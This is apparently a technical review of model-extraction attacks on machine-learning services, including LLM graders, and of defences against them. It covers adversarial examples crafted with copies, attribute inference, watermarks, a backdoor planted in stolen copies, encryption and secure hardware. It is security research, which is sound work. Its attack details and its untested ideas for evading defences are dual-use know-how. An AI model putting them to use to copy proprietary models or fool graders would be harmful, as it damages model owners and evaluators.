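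There is little direct evidence on copying such products from the same base. The closest test is in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), where an attacker tries to recover the owner's fine-tuning examples. The attacker knows either the instructions or the responses and reconstructs the other half from the service's output, the service's scores for each token, and a base model such as Gemma-7B for reference. The attack works with a different base model from the victim's, but it works better with the same one. An attacker who recovers the examples can then fine-tune a new model on them.

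In Tang and colleagues' experiments on passing preferences between small language models, shared pretrained weights mattered much less when the teacher's output revealed the preference directly. A legal assistant's answers to legal questions directly show the skill being copied, so an attacker might copy it nearly as well starting from a different base model of similar quality. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two equally capable open models on the same private data, then try to copy each fine-tuned model starting from each base, using the same questions.

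### Why frontier models are a separate case

The best-known disputes about copying language models concern the most capable commercial systems, whose base weights are secret. Anyone who copies such a system has to start from other weights, so these cases provide no direct evidence of the value of a shared base.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's overall ability from attacks on one chosen skill. Copying overall ability requires a broad set of queries, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses attackers who spread such queries over many accounts. Copying a single skill takes fewer queries and is more like copying a fine-tuned classifier.

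*JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the narrower kind of attack. It targets the ability of language models to grade other models' answers. Companies use these graders to compare models and to train new ones. The victims included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are secret, and open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attacker saw only the victim's final output and assumed nothing about the victim's model family.

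A grader can score one answer, choose the better of two, or rank several. Sun and colleagues asked the graders they were copying only for scores, then derived the choices and rankings from them. If a grader gives three answers to the same question 8, 6 and 3 points, those scores imply three pairwise choices and one ranking. Ten scored answers to one question imply up to 45 pairwise choices. This works because the graders were fairly consistent, with choices derived from their scores matching their direct choices 88.70 per cent of the time on average.

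The study used budgets of roughly 300 and 2,000 queries. The best copies reached 73.3 per cent accuracy on scores, 87.0 per cent on pairwise choices and 71.6 per cent on rankings. An attacker can thus copy a narrow skill quite well, though imperfectly, without the victim's base weights.

### Using a copy to fool the victim

A copy can be valuable even to someone who doesn't want to sell a rival service, because it can help them make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who has the copy's weights can calculate which change will do the most damage, test it on the copy without limit, and send the victim only the finished input.

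The simplest method for images is the fast gradient sign method, which computes

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the image, ∇L measures how the copy's error would respond to a change in each pixel, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries and ε = 0.06. The victim misclassified 82.70 per cent of images altered with the SimCLR copy, and 58.61 per cent of those altered with a copy from a weaker method of unlabelled training. The researchers had built this victim themselves and took the attacker's queries from its training images. On a second dataset, where the queries came from other classes of image, the share with SimCLR was 32.02 per cent.

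Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on text use typing errors. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* describes an attack that uses the copy's gradients to find the words that most influence the copy's answer, then misspells them. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that the victim misclassified. Victims and copies started from BERT-base, and the attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. The comparison column gives the best result from three methods that don't use gradients.

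| Task | Queries | Cost at Google's price | Best comparison method | Copy's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22.10 | 27.5 | 48.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520.00 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| News topics | 112,000 | $112.00 | 25.6 | 47.5 |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7.10 | 52.9 | 64.9 |

With five times as many queries, the gradient method's success rate rose to 76.5 per cent on blogs and 53.6 per cent on news, but fell slightly on Trustpilot.

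The comparison doesn't quite measure what the copy contributes. The results of the other three methods also changed when the copy received more queries, so those methods seem to have used the copy too. The comparison also lacks a control using a BERT model trained on public news or reviews without any of the victim's answers, which matters because misspellings that fool one BERT classifier may fool another anyway.

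Another experiment, on news topics, gives unusually clear evidence about matching backbones because it pairs each of two victims with each of two copies. The table shows, in per cent, the copy's accuracy and the share of altered texts that fooled the victim.

| Victim started from | Copy from BERT-base: accuracy | Copy from BERT-base: victim fooled | Copy from BERT-large: accuracy | Copy from BERT-large: victim fooled |
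|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5 | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| BERT-large | 89.9 | 42.7 | 91.0 | 59.3 |

All four copies were about equally accurate, but each victim was easier to fool using a copy built on the same backbone. Matching the backbone raised the attack's success rate by 13 points on average, while using the larger model raised it by only 3. Either choice changed accuracy by less than 1 point. In this case, an attacker who wants to replace the service can ignore the victim's backbone, but one who wants to fool the service has good reason to find out which backbone it uses.

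Part of the effect may again come from sharing an architecture, but another result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Texts altered with a BERT-base copy fooled a RoBERTa-base victim only 36.4 per cent of the time, against 47.5 per cent for a BERT-base victim, although the two networks have nearly the same design. (RoBERTa may simply cope better with misspellings, and each figure seems to come from a single test.)

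### Inferring private attributes from a copy

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* tests whether a copy can reveal personal details linked to the victim's training texts, such as the age and gender of their authors. After copying the victim, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker obtains similar texts for which the attribute is known. In the experiments these were a tenth of the original dataset, which the victim had not trained on.
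2. The attacker runs them through the copy's backbone and stores the embeddings.
3. The attacker trains a small network to predict the attribute from the embedding.
4. The attacker applies that network to texts from the victim's training data.

The paper reports how often the attacker fails. The table converts this to success in per cent, measured by accuracy for age and gender and by F1 for names. F1 is a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The queries came from different sources than the victim's training data.

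| Embeddings used | News: which people are named | Blogs: age and gender | Trustpilot: age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 50.1 | 50.4 | 61.9 |
| Public BERT without fine-tuning | 30.6 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Copy trained on review queries | 82.1 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| Copy trained on news queries | 84.2 | 66.1 | 63.1 |

The effect is large for news, moderate for blogs and almost absent for Trustpilot, where the attacker did only 1 to 2 points better than by always guessing the most common value. The news result is the least worrying because names are part of an article's text, so an attacker who has the article could read them there, unless the researchers removed them first.

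The attack always requires the text itself. It can suggest the age or gender of a review's author to someone who already has the review, but it doesn't recover unknown reviews from the victim model.

It is also doubtful that the copy learned these attributes from the victim's private data. Copies trained on news queries revealed more about the news articles than copies trained on the victim's own training texts, which scored 77.3. If the victim's answers were leaking private information, copies trained on its own texts should reveal the most. Fine-tuning on any topic task may produce embeddings that separate people and age groups better than those of plain BERT. Comparing the copy with a BERT model fine-tuned on public topic labels, without using the victim, would show whether the copy reveals anything more.

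Giving the copy the same backbone as the victim made little difference to this attack. On Trustpilot, a BERT-base copy of a BERT-base victim predicted age and gender with 64.0 per cent accuracy. With victims built on BERT-large, RoBERTa or XLNet, accuracy was between 61.9 and 63.4 per cent, and the worst of these copies did no better than guessing the most common value.

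## Defences and what each costs the owner

None of the defences below prevents copying, though several make it harder. An owner can return less detailed answers, screen queries, mark the copy, or change or isolate the parts of the model that anyone can download. Many of these measures give honest customers slower, vaguer or occasionally wrong answers.

### Returning only the top label

The simplest defence is to stop returning probabilities. This prevents an attacker from recovering a head on a frozen backbone by solving linear equations, but does much less against one who trains a copy. When Krishna and colleagues hid the probabilities, their MNLI copy lost less than a point of accuracy, and its agreement with the victim fell only from 82.2 to 80.9 per cent. On BoolQ, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and agreement rose by 0.5. They concluded that hiding probabilities isn't a viable defence.

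These tasks have only two or three classes. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers with up to 256 classes, sending 30,000 queries per attack. The table compares copies made by Knockoff Nets, which used probabilities, with copies made by BlackBox Dissector, an attack designed for hard labels.

| Task | Classes | Copy's accuracy: probabilities | Copy's accuracy: hard labels |
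|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.96% | 76.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 52.66% | 40.02% |
| Bird species | 200 | 61.25% | 33.04% |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 73.25% | 50.50% |

The two attacks also differ in other ways, so hard labels may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is 6 points with 10 classes and 13 to 28 points with 100 or more, which fits the earlier results on birds and traffic signs. An owner whose model has many classes gains some protection by hiding probabilities, while the owner of a sentiment classifier gains very little.

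Withholding probabilities hurts customers who use them, for instance to pass doubtful cases to a person. Many products don't show them anyway. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) examined 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone, and all 24 returned only a label.

An owner can also keep returning the probabilities but distort them slightly. According to *HoneypotNet*, this takes a lot of computation, because the service has to work out a new distortion for every query, and attacks that use only the top label can get around it.

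### Screening the queries

Krishna and colleagues built a detector that uses the victim model's logits and final-layer features to recognise artificial queries. They trained it on the task's own examples, labelled real, and queries made from Wikipedia text, labelled fake. They propose that the service give a random answer to any query the detector flags.

The detector correctly classified 99.3 per cent of a mixture of real and Wikipedia-based queries on MNLI, and 98.8 per cent on SQuAD. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on both tasks when the fake queries were random words, which it hadn't seen in training. On MNLI, accuracy dropped to 87.4 per cent when the fakes were real examples with their words shuffled.

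These figures combine missed fakes with false alarms. Half of the SQuAD mixture was real, so with an overall error rate of 1.2 per cent, the service could give random answers to as many as 2.4 per cent of honest questions. The rate might be higher in practice, because customers' questions may not resemble the examples the owner trained on.

An attacker can avoid the detector by sending natural queries on the right topic, which the service can't refuse without also turning away customers. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only for tasks where real queries are hard to collect, such as those that need a paragraph and a matching question. They also warn that an attacker could design nonsense queries that get past it.

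They then tested a victim that could itself refuse to answer. They trained it on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the question-answering task in which a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph. It marked 97.2 per cent of random-word questions and 78.6 per cent of Wikipedia-based ones as unanswerable. The table gives F1 scores. (They aren't comparable with the earlier SQuAD 1.1 scores.)

| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall |
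|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Copy from Wikipedia queries | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Copy from random words | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |

The random-word copy had mostly learned to refuse. Krishna and colleagues point out that an attacker would notice this and could discard most of the refusals before training. The attacker would still pay for the discarded queries. Collecting 87,599 answered questions, the number of queries in the SQuAD 1.1 attack, would take about 409,000 Wikipedia queries or 3.1 million random ones. At the price Krishna and colleagues assumed, this would cost about $540 or $4,100 instead of $115. The owner needs unanswerable questions to train the model on, and the model will sometimes refuse customers' questions by mistake.

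For image services, *Model-Guardian* (2025) detects generated images by the traces that image generators leave in them, and answers those queries with deceptive predictions. It reports better results than eleven other defences against seven attacks that use generated images. Attacks that send real photographs, such as Knockoff Nets, leave no such traces to detect. The defence could also give wrong answers to customers who submit generated images for honest reasons.

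Some detection systems also keep records of each customer's queries, which creates a privacy risk of its own.

### Watermarking the answers

A watermark helps the owner prove a theft afterwards. The service deliberately answers a small random share of queries wrongly and stores those queries with their answers. A copy trained on these answers may memorise the wrong ones, and the owner can check whether a suspected product repeats them.

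Krishna and colleagues planted answers to 0.1 per cent of queries, or about 390 of those sent to the MNLI victim model. The last column of the table shows how often each copy reproduced the planted answers.

| Copy | Passes through the data | Score on real examples | Planted answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, no watermark | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| MNLI, watermark | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| MNLI, watermark | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% |
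| SQuAD, no watermark | 3 | 86.2 F1 | 0.0% |
| SQuAD, watermark | 3 | 86.3 F1 | 5.7% |
| SQuAD, watermark | 10 | 84.8 F1 | 74.7% |

The evidence on MNLI is clear after three training passes, but on SQuAD it is weak unless the attacker trains for longer, which also makes the copy slightly worse. The watermark works only if the owner can query the copy. Krishna and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could avoid detection, such as copying the copy with new queries or returning random answers to any input that appeared in the training queries, but they didn't test how well these work.

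The watermark gives customers one wrong answer in a thousand, which may be acceptable for film reviews but not for medical images. It is also nearly useless against attacks that use few queries, because an attacker who sends 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of receiving even one planted answer.

### A backdoor in the copy

HoneypotNet, which comes from a group that includes several of the StolenLoRA researchers, goes further and plants a weakness that the owner can exploit. The weakness is a backdoor, meaning that a particular patch of pixels makes the copy give a class the owner has chosen. The owner prepares it as follows:

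1. The owner replaces the victim's classification layer with a "honeypot" layer that reads the same features.
2. The owner trains a small stand-in copy on the honeypot layer's answers to unrelated web images, imitating what a thief would do.
3. The owner searches for a patch that makes the stand-in choose the target class whatever else the picture shows.
4. The owner adjusts the honeypot layer to answer ordinary pictures as before, but to choose the target class when the patch is present.
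5. The owner repeats steps 2 to 4, thirty times in the experiments.

The thief's pictures never contain the patch, but the copy still picks up the weakness from the honeypot layer's outputs on ordinary pictures. The method relies on the fact that an input designed to fool one neural network often fools another.

The table shows the results against Knockoff Nets. The patch "succeeds" when the copy gives the target class.

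| Task | Copy's accuracy: undefended | Copy's accuracy: HoneypotNet | Patch succeeds: undefended | Patch succeeds: HoneypotNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% | 82.28% | 12.47% | 59.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% | 50.59% | 0.90% | 85.71% |
| Bird species | 61.25% | 60.04% | 0.14% | 78.31% |
| Caltech-256 | 73.25% | 69.03% | 0.47% | 79.13% |

A tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10 already belong to the target class. Across five attacks, including the one that used hard labels, the patch succeeded 57 to 92 per cent of the time.

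Starting from a different network didn't protect the thief. The victim models were ResNet-34s, and the patch still worked on at least 51 per cent of pictures when the copy was a ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 or DenseNet121. On three of the four tasks, it worked better on VGG16 copies than on ResNet-34 copies.

Wang and colleagues also tested two countermeasures a thief might use. A backdoor-detection method failed to distinguish patched images from clean ones, and a method that removes suspicious neurons left the backdoor working, even when it used 1,000 clean images. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives a second round of copying, one of the countermeasures to watermarking that Krishna and colleagues suggest.

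The copies lost little accuracy, so a thief who keeps the copy private still has a useful model. The owner also takes on a new risk, because the live service uses the honeypot layer, which the owner has trained to respond to the patch. Anyone who discovered the patch could probably fool the service too. On CIFAR-10, patches larger than 6 by 6 pixels also began to fool the original victim model.

### Changing what the attacker can download

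An owner can also try to make the public starting point less useful. Earlier results suggest three ways to do this, but only the third has much direct evidence.

The first defence is to build on a less common backbone, which an attacker is less likely to include among the candidates. No experiment described here tested this as a defence. It could help when the backbone is frozen, since Fu and colleagues' attacker did much better with the victim's own backbone than with CLIP. It should help less after full fine-tuning, as the XLNet copies of BERT showed. The owner might also get weaker features, because backbones become popular partly for their quality.

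The second defence is to continue pretraining the public model on private, unlabelled data before fine-tuning it. This would change the embeddings, so a linear solve with the public version would no longer be exact. How much it would hinder a trained copy can only be inferred. A modest amount of extra pretraining would probably leave the private backbone close to the public one, and an attacker could still use any other good backbone. The owner would pay for the data and the computation.

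The third defence is heavier fine-tuning. Tests by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that it prevents exact recovery of the head but doesn't stop learning-based copying. In Raj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it made most victim models easier to match, because their answers were more often correct. The owner's model may also become somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

### Switching between two adapters

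Wang and colleagues tested a defence for services adapted with LoRA. The owner trains two sets of LoRA weights, L_A and L_B, on the same backbone and picks one at random for each query. Training minimises

loss(L_A) + loss(L_B) − λ·KL(L_A‖L_B)

The first two terms reward correct answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the minus sign rewards disagreement between the adapters. A larger λ puts more weight on disagreement but may make the owner's model less accurate.

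The table gives the accuracy of copies of the bird classifier after 10,000 queries, rounded to whole percentages. For StolenLoRA, the defended figures come from the drops the paper reports, interpreted as percentage points.

| Attack | Victim's backbone: no defence | Victim's backbone: two adapters | Another backbone: no defence | Another backbone: two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 71 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
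| StolenLoRA, random queries | 75 | 52 | 46 | 30 |
| StolenLoRA, selected queries | 73 | 64 | 50 | 36 |

The defence worked far better against web photographs than against generated pictures of birds, which may be because the two adapters mostly agree about birds. The original victim was 88 per cent accurate, and if both adapters kept that accuracy, they would agree on the top label for at least 76 per cent of bird pictures. Most of their disagreement would then be about the less likely classes or about pictures that don't show birds, which is what an attacker with off-topic photographs has to learn from.

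The same reasoning suggests two ways around this defence, which the researchers didn't test. An attacker could keep only the top labels, on which the adapters mostly agree, or send each picture several times and average the answers. Repeating queries would multiply the attacker's query costs by only a small factor. Honest customers would also notice the randomness, since the same picture could get different answers.

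### Giving the backbone away

Some systems take the opposite approach and let the customer run the public backbone. *Gecko* does this to protect customers' data. Its server computes on encrypted inputs using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This is very slow for a whole network, so Gecko encrypts only the private part of the work:

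1. The customer runs a picture through a frozen public backbone and keeps the outputs of many layers, from the earliest to the last. With ResNet50v2 there are 52 groups of outputs.
2. A fixed, public random projection compresses each group to 2,000 numbers, which makes 104,000 in total.
3. The customer encrypts these numbers and sends them to the server.
4. The server applies its private predictor. This multiplies each group by a learned weight, called a gate, and then applies a linear layer. The owner merges the gates into the linear layer after training.
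5. The server returns encrypted logits, shifted so that they average zero. The customer decrypts them and computes the probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, Gecko took about one second and used 10.8 megabytes of traffic per picture. Two systems that protected a complete ResNet-50 took 145 and 188 seconds and used more than a gigabyte. Accuracy was almost the same, 93.51 versus 93.62 per cent.

One worry is that Gecko gives an attacker the exact features that the private predictor uses. A test of this on Caltech101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, used 6,400 ImageNet photographs as queries. The attacker received probabilities and knew the backbone, the projection and the predictor's design. The standard victim for comparison was a ResNet50v2 with an ordinary head.

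| Victim | What the attacker trained | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything | 94.54% | 93.11% |
| Gecko | Everything | 95.48% | 85.71% |
| Gecko | Everything after the frozen backbone | 95.48% | 83.38% |
| Gecko | Only the predictor, with backbone and projection frozen | 95.48% | 55.81% |

Copying Gecko was harder than copying the standard victim, and reusing more of the public parts made the copy worse.

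### Why reuse did not help

The attacker who trained everything also started from Gecko's public backbone, so the last three rows of the table compare ways of using the same starting weights. The attackers who did worse were those who couldn't adjust those weights. This result therefore need not contradict the algebraic attack, where knowing the exact features made copying trivial.

The number of features also matters. A linear layer from 104,000 features to 101 classes has about 10.5 million weights, far too many for 6,400 examples to determine, so it can easily memorise its training examples without learning the task. The owner had the same difficulty on a small dataset of pets, where the predictor without gates scored 100 per cent on its training pictures but only about 70 per cent on new ones, while the version with gates exceeded 90 per cent.

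A second test, on CIFAR-10, compared three attackers to vary the backbone. The first built a Gecko-like copy on a different backbone, the second used the victim's backbone with a new projection, and the third used both of the victim's public parts. Accuracy didn't rise consistently from the first to the third, so matching the victim's backbone brought no clear benefit in this test. By contrast, revealing part of a private model's weights raised the copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries.

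The 7-point gap between the standard victim and Gecko may overstate Gecko's protection. In each test, the copy had the same kind of predictor as its victim, so the copy of Gecko had to learn from 104,000 features. An attacker could instead train an ordinary ResNet50v2 on Gecko's outputs. Gecko was at least as accurate as the standard victim on this task, so that copy might well do better than 85.71 per cent.

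The type of features seems to matter more than their number. *Gecko* found that a version using about 100,000 features from the final layer alone was easier to copy than its mixture of layers, by 19 to 27 points with 200 to 5,000 queries. *Gecko* attributes this to final-layer features having already lost most of the detail in the picture, which leaves a simpler relation between features and answers. This fits Raj and colleagues' argument that strong features make a head easy to learn.

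With this protection, the owner's accuracy hardly improved beyond about 20,000 features, but increasing the number of features from 2,000 to 104,000 raised the time per query from about 0.3 to 1 second and the traffic from 1.3 to 10.8 megabytes. The customer's machine also needs around a gigabyte of memory.

These attackers all trained their copies instead of trying to solve for the predictor directly. Gecko's main predictor is linear in features that the attacker can compute, and the service returns the logits up to a common shift, so in principle about 104,001 queries would be enough to recover it, or fewer if some features are redundant. At the speeds reported for Caltech101, sending the queries one after another would take less than three days and about 1.1 terabytes of traffic. The encryption's small errors might make the solution unreliable, and only a test could settle that. The wide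 feature vector seems to make this attack about 50 times longer than for an ordinary ResNet-50 head with 2,048 features, but not to rule it out.

Gecko's threat model also assumes that customers follow the protocol and encrypt the features of real pictures. The server can't check this because it receives only encrypted numbers. A dishonest customer could send any feature vector, including one with a single non-zero entry, and read off the corresponding weights. Encryption also prevents the owner from using a query detector like the one Krishna and colleagues tested.

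### Shielding part of a model in secure hardware

When an owner installs a model on a customer's phone or computer, the customer may be able to read the weights from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the customer can't inspect. Running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower, so many designs shield only part of the network and run the rest on the graphics processor.

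Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who had the public pretrained model. The attacker copied the exposed weights into the public model, kept the public weights where the victim's were hidden, and trained the result on the victim's hard labels. The number of queries was less than 1 per cent of the size of the victim's training set. The table shows the copies' accuracy for one victim, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. It also shows their average accuracy across 12 victims, as a multiple of the accuracy when the whole model was shielded.

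| What the TEE protects | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.11% | 3.92 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.01% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.84% | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.28% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.51% | 4.28 |
| Private slices (TEESlice) | 10.90% | 1.23 |
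| Whole model | 15.41% | 1.00 |

The first five designs gave little protection because the owner had fine-tuned the whole network before dividing it. The exposed layers therefore contained much of what the model had learned in fine-tuning, and the public weights were good substitutes for the missing ones. The attacker has a strong reason to use the victim's own backbone, since layers from another model wouldn't fit between the exposed ones. The four designs with an adjustable share of computation in the TEE would have needed an average share of 82 to 95 per cent to match the protection of full shielding.

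Disguising the exposed weights has also failed when the attacker can compare them with the public version. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95 per cent of ShadowNet's disguised weights. *MirageNet* (2026) notes that the close similarity between private and public weights helps attackers undo such disguises. ArrowCloak (2025) was meant to hide this similarity, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it without querying the victim (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026). Their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. A much stronger disguise reduced agreement to 48 per cent for a BERT sentiment model, no better than guessing, but required more work inside the TEE. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes another attack on disguised language models.

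Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The owner freezes a public backbone, adds small private layers called slices between its layers, and trains only the slices. The owner then removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's. The slices and the backbone's non-linear layers run inside the TEE. The rest of the backbone runs on the graphics processor, so the exposed weights are ones that anyone could already download. The TEE also adds a random mask to everything it sends to the graphics processor, to hide the slices' outputs.

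On average, TEESlice kept about 5 per cent of the computation in the TEE. A ResNet-18 victim model protected by TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images per second, compared with 8 when the TEE held the whole model and 289 with no protection. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, although on CIFAR-100 it fell from 79.94 to 76.79 per cent.

TEESlice didn't always protect as well as shielding the whole model. On CIFAR-10, copies of a VGG16 victim reached 30.87 per cent accuracy with TEESlice and 14.62 per cent with full shielding. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100, they found no significant difference between the two. *TEESlice* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports an average multiple of 1.32, compared with 3.85 for the best earlier design.

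*TensorShield* (2025) applies a related idea to models that the owner has already fine-tuned. It compares the victim model with the public one and prioritises hiding weights that are important to the victim but play a different role in the public model. If the public model can already do part of the task, hiding the corresponding weights protects little. But the exposed weights still come from the fine-tuned model, so this design depends on choosing the right weights to hide.

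Complete shielding limits the attacker to sending queries, but an attacker who can send thousands of them can still train a copy in the usual way. The low accuracies in the table come from attacks that used at most 500 hard labels for CIFAR-100.
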